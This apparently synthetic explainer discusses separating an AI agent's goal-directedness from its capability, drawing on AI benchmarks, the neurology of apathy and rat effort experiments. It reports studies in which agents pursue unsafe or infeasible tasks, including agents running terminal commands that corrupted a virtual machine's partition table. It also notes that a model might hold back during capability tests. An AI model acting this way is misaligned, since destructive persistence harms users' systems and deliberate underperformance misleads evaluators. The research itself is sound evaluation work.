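# Measuring goal-directedness in AI systems separately from capability

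## What does it mean to separate goal-directedness from capability?

Goal-directedness is an AI system's tendency to use its resources and capabilities toward a goal. Capability is what the system can achieve when it makes full use of its resources. Performance is what it actually achieves on a given task, which depends on its capability, its goal-directedness and the test conditions. Psychologists and neurologists have long made a similar distinction in animals and patients, between being able to do something and being ready to start it and keep at it. The distinction is newer for AI systems, and researchers disagree about where the boundary lies and how far anyone can measure the two separately.

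### Two agents with nearly the same score

Suppose two AI agents, programs that work through a task step by step, face the same tasks. Agent A solves a task with probability 0.5 on each attempt and stops after one attempt. Agent B solves a task with probability 0.2 on each attempt and tries up to three times. B fails only if all three attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. A tester would need tens of thousands of tasks to tell 0.488 from 0.5 with any confidence, even though A is much more skilled and B is more persistent.

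If attempts are independent, an agent with success probability p per attempt that makes up to n attempts has the score

S = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The tester sees only S, and many pairs of p and n produce the same S. A score of 0.5 fits one attempt at p = 0.5, two attempts at p ≈ 0.29, or ten at p ≈ 0.07. One number cannot fix two unknowns. The tester can get out of this by measuring one of the unknowns independently, for instance by scoring first attempts only, and then working out the other from S. Or the tester can vary something that affects only one of them, such as the number of attempts that the test imposes:

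| Attempts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the agent makes by itself | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| One, imposed | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Up to three, imposed | 0.875 | 0.488 |
| Up to ten, imposed | 0.999 | 0.893 |

An agent's capability under a given limit on attempts is its score when the test makes it use every attempt. With a limit of three, A achieves 57% of its capability when the test doesn't force it to use them all, and B achieves 100%. With a limit of ten, A achieves 50% and B achieves 55%, so the difference almost disappears. A claim about how fully an agent uses its capability therefore has to specify the conditions.

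Real attempts are rarely independent, since an agent may repeat its mistake or learn from it. It can retry only if it notices that it failed, and noticing is itself a skill. There may also be more than two unknowns. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, was motivated by the problem that scores don't show whether an agent lacked the necessary facts, had them but used them badly, or stalled later on.

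More persistence does not always raise the score either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares models with people in a game where players fill nets and may abandon one goal for another. Qwen3 32B stuck to its goals about as much as people did but filled fewer nets, perhaps because it made worse choices after abandoning a goal. GPT-5 chose as well as people did after switching goals, but it held on too long before switching and also filled fewer nets. These two problems could not have been distinguished from the number of filled nets alone.

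### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to compute which piece of text is likely to come next. Running it repeatedly produces an answer. By itself, it cannot open a file or detect that a command it wrote has failed. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for a system that works in a loop with external tools. The model's output triggers an action in some environment, and the result comes back to the model as new input. The harness is the software that runs this loop. It supplies the tools, feeds back the results and determines when a run ends. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

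OSWorld, a widely used benchmark, has all of these parts. The harness gives the model an instruction and a view of a computer desktop, the model responds with mouse or keyboard commands, and the harness executes them and returns the new screen state. The run ends when the model returns DONE or FAIL, or reaches a maximum number of steps. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Just Do It!?* on OSWorld and kept its default maximum of 15 steps.

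A run can end because the model gave up or because the harness cut it off, and the records do not always distinguish the two. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports 24 "early stops" for one web agent and 28 for another. The category covers runs that hit the step limit, 30 by default, and runs that broke down in repeated actions or invalid commands, so these counts do not show how often the agents gave up. If a harness ended every run after the first attempt, agent B would score 0.2, and the result would not show that it would have kept going. Scores and persistence figures therefore describe a model together with its harness.

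### Four senses of "goal-directed"

Psychologists contrast goal-directed action with habit. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for goal-directed action: it reflects knowledge of the link between the action and its consequence, and the subject wants the outcome at the moment of choice. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) describes the matching tests, in which the experimenter changes either the causal link or the value of the outcome (usually by outcome devaluation) and checks whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Persistence is not a criterion. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is persistent but not goal-directed in this sense.

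Language models raise the same difficulty. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) let models measure the height of a block as often as they liked. Some models, mostly the weaker ones, got stuck repeating the same output. Everitt and colleagues concede that the number of measurements does not distinguish habit from deliberation. Agent B's three attempts could be the same kind of loop.

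Clinical definitions of apathy treat goal-directed behaviour as an amount. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (Levy and Dubois, 2006) defines apathy as a quantitative reduction of voluntary, goal-directed behaviour. *Apathy in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) adds that the decline is relative to the person's own earlier level and that the loss of self-initiated action is a defining feature. The amount of goal-directed behaviour depends on ability as well as drive. *Apathy in Frontotemporal Degeneration* (2015) divides such behaviour into at least initiation, planning and motivation, so a patient who can no longer plan does less and may count as apathetic. The emphasis on self-initiated action also fits AI agents awkwardly, because most of them start work when a user instructs them to.

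When philosophers and many AI safety researchers say that a system has a goal, they mean that the goal best explains what the system does. The idea goes back to Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" treats a system as having beliefs and desires whenever this predicts its behaviour better than its physics or design would, so even a thermostat can qualify. Fitting the behaviour isn't enough, since one can always posit a system that values doing exactly what it did. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal measure in this spirit, maximum entropy goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that no such measure can be objective, and that it shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This limits claims about what goals a system has, but it is less of a problem for comparing two agents under the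 same formal model.

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Most models they tested could estimate the height of a block fairly well from repeated noisy measurements when that was the whole task. When the estimate was the first step in building a tower, the same models took fewer measurements and often built a worse tower than they could have. This shortfall separates agent A from agent B, and the researchers score it by comparing a model's actual performance with what its capabilities would allow.

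The definition concerns only the given goal, so a low score can reflect a competing goal. For example, a model whose training rewarded short answers may put brevity ahead of the tower. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and point out that people and animals also trade off their explicit goals against saving energy.

### Bad at a goal and still directed at it

Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, argues that a system can have a goal without being able to reach it. Shimi was responding to some writers who had extended Dennett's view by expecting a system with a goal to reach it. It makes sense to describe AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as directed at winning, because it usually wins. Against AlphaZero, a stronger program, it consistently loses, but only its opponent has changed, so it would be strange to say that it no longer aims at winning. Shimi grants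 that some minimum of competence may be necessary, since it becomes debatable whether a bad enough player is trying to win at all.

Shimi then tried to define what is left when one takes competence away, and named it focus. The construction runs as follows.

1. Take a system, described as a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation), and a goal, described as a set of states of the world.
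2. Give a reward of 1 to every state in the goal and 0 to every other state.
3. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a policy so that it earns more reward, can produce from this reward. Include the half-trained ones.
4. Measure the distance between the system's policy and this collection, for example by the share of situations in which the actions differ. The smaller the distance, the greater the focus.

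Step 3 allows weak players to count as focused on a goal. For example, a poor Go player counts as fully focused on winning if it plays as some learner partway through its training would.

But if training can be arbitrarily short, every policy belongs to the collection, because training can start from that policy and last no time. Every system would then have maximal focus on every goal. Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update the value of every state at least once. Readers pointed out that a Go program that had visited every state would be extremely capable, so the measure would again depend on capability. They also gave the example of someone who likes sweet things and bites into an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. The bite is sensible, but it would count against the person's focus because a learner that had already tried everything would have left the fruit alone.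 Shimi dropped the condition and had no replacement for it. Very broad goals are another problem, because every system has maximal focus on the goal "any state".

Focus is therefore not a usable measure, but the Go example still holds because it does not depend on the formula. A reply under the post offers an arguably better formal idea. It describes a model of agents that plan by searching through possible moves, with one parameter for how good the search is and another for how much computation the agent spends on it. An agent can find the right answer by searching well for a short time or badly for a long time. These two cases correspond to agents A and B, and the model has a separate parameter for each unknown.

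There is some evidence that a language model can fail in the way Shimi describes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes, and trained a classifier to decode the model's internal activity into a map of where it represented itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Some of that agreement must be chance, since there were only four moves to choose from. Still, a good part of the failure seems to come from the model heading for the goal on a faulty map.

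In January 2021 Shimi and two collaborators followed the post with a survey of how researchers had used the term. They used it to develop tests for any proposed definition, including that a more goal-directed system should adapt better to changed circumstances and have goals that reach further into the future. They also distinguished how far a system can get, such as which opponents it can beat at chess, from how efficiently it gets there, such as how many moves it takes to win. They found that most of the literature requires only a minimum of the first but expects efficiency to rise with goal-directedness. This only partly separates goal-directedness from capability, because a stronger chess player also wins in fewer moves without trying any harder. Everitt and colleagues later listed the survey among works that equate goal-directedness with task performance, which is roughly right about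 its treatment of efficiency but unfair to what it says about reaching the goal.

### What a capability score leaves out

A tester who treats A's score of 0.5 as the limit of its capability will be wrong as soon as someone changes the harness. Two automatic messages telling A to try again would raise its score to 0.875 without any new training. The higher score would be a pleasant surprise if the tasks were office work, but the tester's mistake would be serious if they were steps in a cyberattack and the tester had declared the system too weak to be dangerous.

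Persistence also carries risks of its own. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for AI systems that use unsafe or unethical means toward a longer-term goal. Shayegani and colleagues looked for a nearby fault that they call blind goal-directedness, a bias to pursue the user's goal regardless of feasibility, safety or context. Their 90 tasks contain hidden harms, missing details or contradictions, and they scored separately whether an agent set out on the undesirable course and whether it completed it. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both set out on it in 84.4% of tasks. GPT-4.1 completed it in 54.1%, Qwen2.5-7B in 21.1%. Anyone counting only completed harm would rate the small model safer, when what it mostly lacked was the capability to finish. (Another language model did the scoring, and the authors checked it against human judges only on runs by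 GPT-4.1, so the exact tie deserves some caution.)

One of the tasks was to create a swap partition of 20,000 gigabytes, far more than the disk could hold. After failing in the graphical interface, agents tried sensitive terminal commands, which sometimes corrupted the partition table and left the virtual machine unable to start. The agents caused this damage by persisting with a task that no amount of skill could have completed.

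Skill at completing tasks is also a poor guide to when an agent will hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests 17 models in four harnesses on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and leave the other alone. Mean accuracy was 80.6% on the tasks to carry out and 59.1% on the tasks to leave alone, and every model except Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on the latter. An agent that wrongly goes ahead may be too ready to act, or it may have missed the sign that something was wrong, and a single accuracy figure does not show which.

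## Can brain damage remove drive and leave ability intact?

Damage to small regions deep in the brain can turn an energetic person into one who sits in a chair all day but still answers questions sensibly and does what other people ask. Neurologists call this syndrome auto-activation deficit, psychic akinesia or athymhormia. It is one of the clearest examples of people losing drive while remaining able, although few patients kept every ability intact.

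### Patients who act only when prompted

The neurologist Dominique Laplane first described the syndrome in 1981. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) reviews the early cases. One of Laplane's patients fell ill after a wasp sting, another after carbon monoxide poisoning. Scans suggested damage on both sides of the brain to the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that help to start and organise movement. The wasp-sting patient had no muscle weakness and kept surprisingly good intellectual abilities, but did nothing and had no spontaneous thoughts. The carbon monoxide patient was just as inactive but acted properly on command. Laplane inferred that the brain has a system for starting thoughts and actions from within, and that the lesions had disabled it while sparing responses to outside demands.

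In 1988 Habib and Michel Poncet reported two patients whose small strokes had damaged the head of the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, on both sides. One, a retired police officer of 64, made no plans, never asked for food even after more than 24 hours without any, and ate dishes he used to dislike as readily as his favourites. His test results were normal except for moderate impairments on two tests of frontal lobe function, the Stroop test (naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour) and the Wisconsin card sorting test (working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback).

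The other patient was a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After his strokes, he would sit opposite the neurologist, motionless and silent, until he was asked a question, which he answered briefly and to the point. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about while he sat there, he always said he had been thinking about nothing. His memory was intact and his general intelligence was high, but he failed to find the first rule of the card sorting test in 50 trials. He still taught occasionally, as a routine, and his condition did not change in more than seven years.

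Ali-Chérif and colleagues in Marseille described three more patients with carbon monoxide poisoning, whose activity closely followed outside stimulation. Without a demand or an order, they did not begin even the most habitual actions. They did everything correctly while the stimulation lasted, but tended to stop when it ended. The youngest, a woman of 19, sat all day on the village bench where her parents had left her for a short rest. Another time she got badly sunburnt because she did not follow the shade as it moved. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, a popular account of the syndrome, reports that patients pass tests of intelligence and memory as long as the examiner keeps urging them on, and that they soon fall back into silence. It gives no scores for the same patient with and without urging, which would be the most direct evidence. Habib also notes that prompting sometimes fails.

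A test score depends on both drive and ability, so an examiner who wants to measure such a patient's ability has to supply the missing drive. But a prompt can also do some of the patient's planning. "Go on" contains almost no information about the task, whereas "now put on the other shoe" supplies the next step of a plan. A patient who improves only with instructions like the second may have lost the ability to plan. Mr. M, the man in the magazine's title, had two brain tumours, the larger of which pressed on his basal ganglia. He stopped swimming in his own pool and sank, aware that he was drowning, until his daughter dived in after him. Then he swam up by himself. Seeing her cannot have taught him to swim, so if the anecdote is accurate, the prompt seems to have supplied only the drive.

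*Rethinking apathy assessment in neurological disorders* (De Noreña-Martínez, Ríos-Lago and colleagues, 2026) interprets prompting differently. It suggests that a patient who does more with structure or cues may have kept the drive and lost only self-initiation, while a patient who stays disengaged even when the task demands very little is more likely to have lost the drive itself. By that rule, many people with auto-activation deficit would count as having kept their drive. The disagreement is partly about what "drive" means. If it includes the readiness to start, a professor who answers well but never speaks first has lost much of his drive. Under either definition, his good answers show that he was able to talk.

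The failures on the card sorting test are harder to interpret. These patients may have lost some of their ability to form rules. But the test also requires patients to keep coming up with new guesses without being prompted, so a loss of drive could lower the score too.

Following a patient over time can help separate lost drive from lost ability when a single examination cannot. Habib cites a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals from the basal ganglia to the frontal cortex. He stayed in bed every morning until someone urged him to get up and dress, then went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day. At first he also had problems with memory and abstract reasoning. These cleared up gradually over 12 months but the inertia remained, so poor memory or reasoning could no longer explain it.

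### Degrees and kinds of apathy

Clinicians often rank disorders of drive by severity, from apathy to abulia to akinetic mutism, in which a patient is awake but hardly moves or speaks. Van Reekum and colleagues (2005), in *Apathy*, suggest that abulia may simply be severe apathy. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* also ranks abulia as more severe than apathy, and the neurologist Miller Fisher regarded abulia as a minor form of akinetic mutism. Levy and Dubois, in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, call auto-activation deficit the most severe form of apathy, which would put it close to abulia.

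This usage is not universal. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* (Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues, 2018) lists abulia, akinetic mutism and auto-activation deficit as other names for apathy. Habib discusses 25 patients with caudate strokes, whose doctors diagnosed abulia in 15 and psychic akinesia in three, and suspects that the two conditions differed only in degree.

Levy and Dubois distinguish three forms of apathy, so two patients with equally severe apathy may have different underlying problems. In emotional apathy, feelings no longer guide action, and the patient makes no effort to reach outcomes they would once have valued. Levy and Dubois link this form to damage in the lower and inner part of the prefrontal cortex and in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the basal ganglia's input region. In cognitive apathy, the patient has difficulty planning an activity. The probable sites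 of damage are the outer, upper part of the prefrontal cortex and the region of the caudate nucleus connected with it. In auto-activation deficit, the patient fails to start thoughts and actions from within, while externally driven behaviour is relatively spared. This form usually follows damage to the inner part of the globus pallidus on both sides.

Cognitive apathy makes drive hard to separate from ability, because a person who cannot plan a meal may cook as rarely as one who no longer bothers. De Noreña-Martínez and colleagues call the first problem a capacity constraint and the second a deficit of volitional drive. They point out that problems with planning or working memory can prevent people from carrying out an intention even though they still want to. Reminders and a structured routine may be enough for a person who cannot plan, while a loss of drive may need medication or behavioural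 therapy.

A loss of ability may also reduce drive over time, because people who expect their actions to fail tend to stop trying. A clinician who first sees the patient at that stage will find both problems.

### The same brain regions in different diseases

Le Heron, Apps and Husain (2018), in *The anatomy of apathy*, reviewed brain imaging studies of apathy in Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, stroke and several rarer conditions. The studies repeatedly linked apathy to the ventral striatum and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which is on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. One of the better-controlled studies scanned 44 people with Parkinson's disease before an operation to implant stimulating electrodes in the brain. Low metabolism in the right ventral striatum predicted an increase in apathy after the operation. Another study followed 100 consecutive patients with strokes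 in the territory of the anterior cerebral artery, which supplies the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Apathy developed in 43% of them, and the risk was higher if the damage included the cingulate region or certain neighbouring areas.

These diseases harm the brain in very different ways, so the shared location suggests that apathy depends more on which circuit is damaged than on the cause of the damage. Le Heron, Apps and Husain propose that the circuit supports the willingness to work, the willingness to keep working and the learning of what is worth working for. Both kinds of willingness belong to drive, but the learning looks more like an ability, so the circuit that researchers most often connect with motivation may not serve drive alone.

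The match between location and symptom is also loose. A study of 240 people who carried or had recently developed Huntington's disease found no relation between apathy and brain structure, though few of them were very apathetic. The largest study of brain structure and apathy in Parkinson's disease found no relation between apathy and grey matter volume. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (Bhatia and Marsden, 1994), a survey of published cases, found abulia in only 28% of patients with caudate lesions and 10% of those with lesions of the lentiform nucleus, which contains the globus pallidus.

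Results for the frontal lobes conflict. Van Reekum and colleagues cite a study of 16 patients in which apathy followed 12.5% of lesions on the inner side of the lobe and 62.5% of those on the outer side. In another study, five of seven patients with damage to the lower inner region of both lobes had apathy, compared with three of 14 with frontal damage elsewhere. With so few patients, the contradiction could easily be due to chance.

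According to Habib, the syndrome occurs only when damage interrupts a loop between the frontal cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus on both sides of the brain, although not necessarily at the same point on each side. One patient had a stroke in the right caudate nucleus but developed the syndrome only after a second stroke several years later, in the white matter of the left frontal lobe. Habib concedes that some patients with damage on one side also have abulia, but suggests that it may be temporary.

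Laplane favoured a different mechanism, in which lesions of the basal ganglia reduce activity across the whole frontal cortex. If so, drive and the thinking that depends on the frontal cortex should recover together, but in the travelling salesman they did not.

### Ability lost and drive preserved

The salesman and the professor kept or regained abilities but lacked drive. A sceptic could reply that acting on one's own initiative is harder than answering questions. Moderate damage to a single general ability could then stop patients from initiating action while leaving them able to answer questions, without any separate drive being lost. A double dissociation would answer this objection, because it would include a patient who had lost ability but kept drive, which the difference in difficulty could not explain.

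The reverse pattern is common in ordinary life, where people with physical disabilities or slowed thinking often want to do things they can no longer manage. But evidence for separate circuits requires cases of both patterns after damage within the same system, and these are rare. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, cite a suitable pair. Mori and colleagues (1996) described a patient with damage to the lower part of the globus pallidus on both sides, who lost drive but had no impairment of executive functions (the abilities to plan, switch between rules and suppress habitual responses). Haaxma and colleagues (1993) described a patient with damage to the upper part on both sides, who had impaired executive functions but no loss of self-activation.

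Riveros and colleagues describe another patient, LD, whose drive returned while his executive impairment remained. LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, had a cardiac arrest after a heroin overdose and spent 15 days in a coma. When he woke, he did not speak or start any activity without stimulation. Four months after the arrest, the examiners could not complete their tests because he lacked initiative. Between follow-up tests at 15 and 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%, and he began to go shopping and choose films to watch. His general cognitive scores barely changed. He went from 124 to 127 on the Mattis dementia rating scale, where healthy people score about 140, and from 22 to 20 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, where they score about 28. He still depended on other people to plan anything complex.

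On a memory test at 15 months, he recalled 15 words without help (the normal score is 39) and 40 when the examiner gave cues (the normal score is 46). At 36 months he recalled 13 words without help and 40 with cues, so he needed the cues as much as before, even though most of his drive had come back. Dependence on prompts can therefore come from a memory problem and is not in itself evidence of lost drive.

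LD's case does not cleanly separate drive from ability. His brain injury was diffuse, and he also had a movement disorder that may have hidden some of the recovery. Some of his cognitive scores also improved. At 36 months he could name nine words beginning with a given letter, up from three at 15 months, although healthy people manage about 16. The test requires him to keep producing words unaided, so the gain may itself reflect returning drive.

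Damage to the lower part of the globus pallidus can also affect more than drive. Riveros and colleagues mention another patient with damage there, again with intact cognition, who developed guilt, hopelessness and other symptoms of severe depression. Levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, did nothing for LD's inertia, but Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, report that dopamine treatment reversed insensitivity to reward in a patient with profound apathy. Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, suspected that auto-activation deficit in general is a failure to turn an expected reward into action, and compared how hard patients squeezed a grip on instruction and for money.

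Researchers have therefore documented a double dissociation between drive and executive ability, but the evidence comes from a handful of patients with different injuries. These cases make it likely that the two can fail separately. They provide little evidence about how often this happens, and most people with apathy have much less selective damage.

### How clinicians rate apathy

Apathy affects roughly half of people with Alzheimer's disease and perhaps 30% of those with Parkinson's disease. Many of them are also forgetful, depressed or slow to move, so a clinician has to decide how much of their inactivity is apathy. Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues reproduce an interview with a patient who has disease of the small blood vessels in the brain. The doctor asks what a fly on the wall would see at her home now and would have seen a few years earlier. She mostly watches television now, but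 she used to be always busy, going out shopping, reading, knitting and sewing her daughter's clothes. She says "absolutely nothing" stops her from reading, except that she can't be bothered. Her mood is good, and she enjoys the cinema when her daughter takes her. The interview shows that she does less than she used to without an obvious physical obstacle or low mood, and that she still enjoys an activity when someone else starts it.

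The diagnostic criteria that Robert and colleagues published in 2018 formalise this kind of judgement. They require:

- a reduction in goal-directed activity compared with the patient's previous level;
- symptoms in at least two of three areas (behaviour and cognition, emotion, and social interaction), present most of the time for at least four weeks;
- significant impairment in daily life;
- symptoms that go beyond what physical disability, reduced consciousness, drugs or a major change in the patient's surroundings can explain.

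Needing prompts is a symptom in the area of behaviour and cognition, and so is giving up sooner when a problem becomes difficult. But a patient with symptoms only in emotion and social interaction also meets the second requirement, so the diagnosis does not always imply a loss of persistence.

Rating scales measure how severe apathy is. Marin and colleagues published the oldest scale designed specifically for apathy, the Apathy Evaluation Scale, in 1991. It has 18 items on interest, initiative and emotional response, each with four levels, and a maximum score of 72. Higher scores mean more apathy, and proposed cut-offs lie between 34 and 37. The scale has versions for the patient, an informant such as a relative, and a clinician who conducts an interview.

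Three later scales are also widely used. The Lille Apathy Rating Scale is a structured interview for people with Parkinson's disease. The Dimensional Apathy Scale gives separate scores for executive, emotional and initiation problems, which roughly match Levy and Dubois's three forms. The Apathy Motivation Index began as a questionnaire for healthy people and covers behavioural, social and emotional apathy. De Noreña-Martínez and colleagues collected the following figures from validation studies. All are correlations or similar coefficients, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

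| Scale | Items | Same person tested twice | With the Apathy Evaluation Scale | With a depression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apathy Evaluation Scale | 18 | 0.76 self, 0.99 clinician | – | 0.23 self, 0.22 informant, 0.18 clinician |
| Lille Apathy Rating Scale | 33 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Dimensional Apathy Scale | 24 | 0.84 (short form) | 0.75 | 0.52 self, 0.36 informant |
| Apathy Motivation Index | 18 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.26 (behavioural and social parts) |

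The studies used different depression questionnaires and different groups of patients, so the last column can't be used to rank the scales. Figures for a single scale are easier to compare. An apathy scale should correlate strongly with other measures of apathy and weakly with measures of depression, a property called discriminant validity. The self-report version of the Apathy Evaluation Scale fails this test. It correlates at 0.22 with the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, a broader instrument that includes apathy, and at 0.23 with that instrument's depression score. The informant version does better, at 0.49 and 0.22, and the clinician version is in between, at 0.27 and 0.18. Yet de Noreña-Martínez and colleagues describe the informant version as the worst of the three at distinguishing apathy from depression.

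Apathy is confused with depression partly because several depression scales count loss of interest as a symptom. The clearest difference is that people with apathy tend to be indifferent and untroubled, while people with depression feel sad and hopeless. Mistaking apathy for depression can do harm, because the most common antidepressants do little for apathy and may make it worse.

The Dimensional Apathy Scale avoids relying on how often patients act or how much they get done, so that people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which paralyses the muscles, do not appear apathetic merely because they cannot move. The Lille interview distinguishes a patient's own disengagement from inactivity imposed by circumstances.

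The main difficulty in dementia is that patients may not notice how they have changed. The Lille interview includes items on self-awareness, and researchers later added a caregiver version to the Apathy Motivation Index. The Dementia Apathy Interview and Rating has caregivers compare the patient with the time before the illness. Informants are not always reliable either. Two clinicians who used the Apathy Evaluation Scale agreed closely (0.94), but when informants rated people with Alzheimer's disease twice, two weeks apart, their scores agreed at only 0.44. Caregivers can also cause some of the inactivity they report by doing too much for the patient or expecting too little.

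Surroundings also matter. Van Reekum and colleagues cite a study in which 84% of 69 nursing home residents had apathy, the highest rate they found in any group, and suggest that severe illness or a lack of stimulation might explain it. The Person–Environment Apathy Rating, a scale for such institutions, therefore has separate items for the resident's apathy and for how much stimulation the place offers.

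De Noreña-Martínez and colleagues highly recommend the Apathy Evaluation Scale for clinical work and research, although it reduces several kinds of apathy to one total. Newer scales give a more detailed profile but have less evidence behind them. A 2021 systematic review rated the evidence for the Dimensional Apathy Scale's reliability as very low quality, and found insufficient support for the validity of the Apathy Motivation Index in older people and people with dementia. Ratings by patients, informants and clinicians often differ, and no scale cleanly separates a lack of drive from a lack of ability. De Noreña-Martínez and colleagues want clinicians to combine the scales with tasks that measure how much effort a person will make for a reward, with the effort adjusted to what that person can manage.

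### A trained model's past and its unprompted behaviour

The ratings work as well as they do because the clinician compares patients with how they used to be and looks at what they do unprompted. The professor, for example, still gave some lectures and attended meetings after his strokes, and a stranger might have taken him for a quiet man nearing retirement. Only people who remembered him starting work at three in the morning could see how much he had changed.

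A trained AI model has no equivalent of a patient's condition before brain damage. A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training, is an imperfect substitute because later training may have changed the model's capability as well as its readiness to persist, much as LD's cardiac arrest affected both his thinking and his drive. Comparing the model with other models is no better, because they differ in capability too.

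A more promising baseline is the same model's performance under conditions that bring out what it can do, as in the work of Everitt and colleagues. The tester then measures how far the model falls short of its present capability, rather than how far it has declined from an earlier state. This approach has the same weakness as LD's first examination. If the model holds back during the capability test, the baseline will be too low and the shortfall will look smaller than it is.

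Unprompted behaviour in patients has no exact counterpart in AI agents, but a tester can compare what an agent does after the user's first instruction alone with what it does when a further message tells it to go on, as an examiner urges on a patient. The message should be as bare as possible, because any hint about the next step would help the agent plan. Even "go on" implies that the work is unfinished, which may be all the help an agent needs if it stopped because it had overlooked its own mistake.

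## How do experiments separate willingness to work from ability to work?

Neurologists have to study whatever injury a patient has, but experimenters can change one thing at a time, such as how much food is on offer or how much work it takes to get it. Many experiments also alter dopamine, a chemical messenger between nerve cells, in the nucleus accumbens. This region is part of the ventral striatum, which brain imaging studies have repeatedly linked to apathy.

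A rat that stops working for food may be unwilling to work, but it may also be too weak, not hungry, or unable to remember where the food is. A good experimental design has to rule out these other explanations.

### A barrier in a maze

In *Anhedonia or Anergia*, Salamone (1994) trained rats in a T-shaped maze with four food pellets in one arm and two in the other. For some rats, a 44-centimetre-high barrier stood in the way of the four pellets. The others could walk freely into both arms. Salamone then injected 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that destroys dopamine-releasing nerve fibres, into the nucleus accumbens of some rats in each condition. This reduced dopamine there to 20 to 24% of the level in control rats.

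With the barrier in place, the depleted rats chose the four pellets less often than before. Without it, depletion had no effect on their choices, so they could still tell the arms apart and still preferred four pellets to two. A low dose of haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, had the same effects.

A rat that could no longer climb the barrier would also switch to the open arm. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine depletions alter relative response allocation* (Cousins, 1996) tested for this possibility by leaving the open arm empty for some rats, so that they had to climb to eat. Depletion only modestly reduced how often these rats chose the barrier arm, and they recovered by the second week. Depleted rats that could get two pellets without climbing avoided the barrier throughout the three weeks of testing. Depletion had therefore not made the rats unable to climb or limited how often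 they could.

In *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats*, all the rats chose the larger, harder-to-get reward on more than 75% of trials before surgery. After damage to the frontal cortex or the dopamine system, rats at first chose it on fewer than 20% of trials, while rats that had sham surgery still chose it on more than half.

Another control puts a barrier in both arms, so that the larger reward takes no more effort to reach than the smaller one. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (Salamone, Correa and colleagues, 2018) reports that haloperidol did not change the choices of mice in this condition. Barriers can also deter animals for reasons unrelated to effort. Chemotherapy, for example, can damage the nerves in the paws, so in *Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks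 in rats*, the easy arm had a flat surface with the same texture as the barrier.

The depleted rats were also slower to set off, with or without a barrier. But Morita and Kato (2018) point out in *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* that this slowness soon passed, while the change in the rats' choices lasted. Slowness alone therefore does not explain the choices.

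Morita and Kato also show that the results may not be about effort. They simulated a rat that moves through the maze in steps and learns a value for each possible move. The simulation has no penalty for climbing the barrier, which only adds a step before the food. Learned values fade by 1% per step, and dopamine signals restore them when an outcome is better than predicted. If depletion reduces each update to a quarter of its normal size, the value of the longer route fades too far and the simulated rat goes to the nearer food. To reproduce the recovery in rats without an alternative, Morita and Kato had to assume that the signal for food received grows stronger in the weeks after depletion. That assumption comes from recordings in rats with damage elsewhere in the dopamine system. On this account, depleted rats can still climb the barrier but avoid it because what they have learned has changed,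 so the experiment doesn't show that the effort of climbing deters them more than before.

### When each reward costs more than the last

In a progressive ratio task, an animal has to press a lever more times for each successive reward. The breakpoint is the ratio at which it quits, for example the highest ratio it reaches before going two minutes without earning food. The breakpoint comes closer to measuring persistence than a single choice in a maze does.

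A breakpoint depends on both the reward and the work. Suppose that a pellet is worth R to a rat and each press costs it c. If the rat continues as long as a pellet is worth the presses, it quits at about

n = R / c

With R = 60 and c = 1, the breakpoint is 60. Halving the value of the food (R) or doubling the effort of a press (c) would lower it to 30, and the experimenter could not tell from the breakpoint which had happened. In real experiments, raising the height of the lever lowers breakpoints. Salamone and colleagues therefore warn against treating the breakpoint as a pure measure of how rewarding something is.

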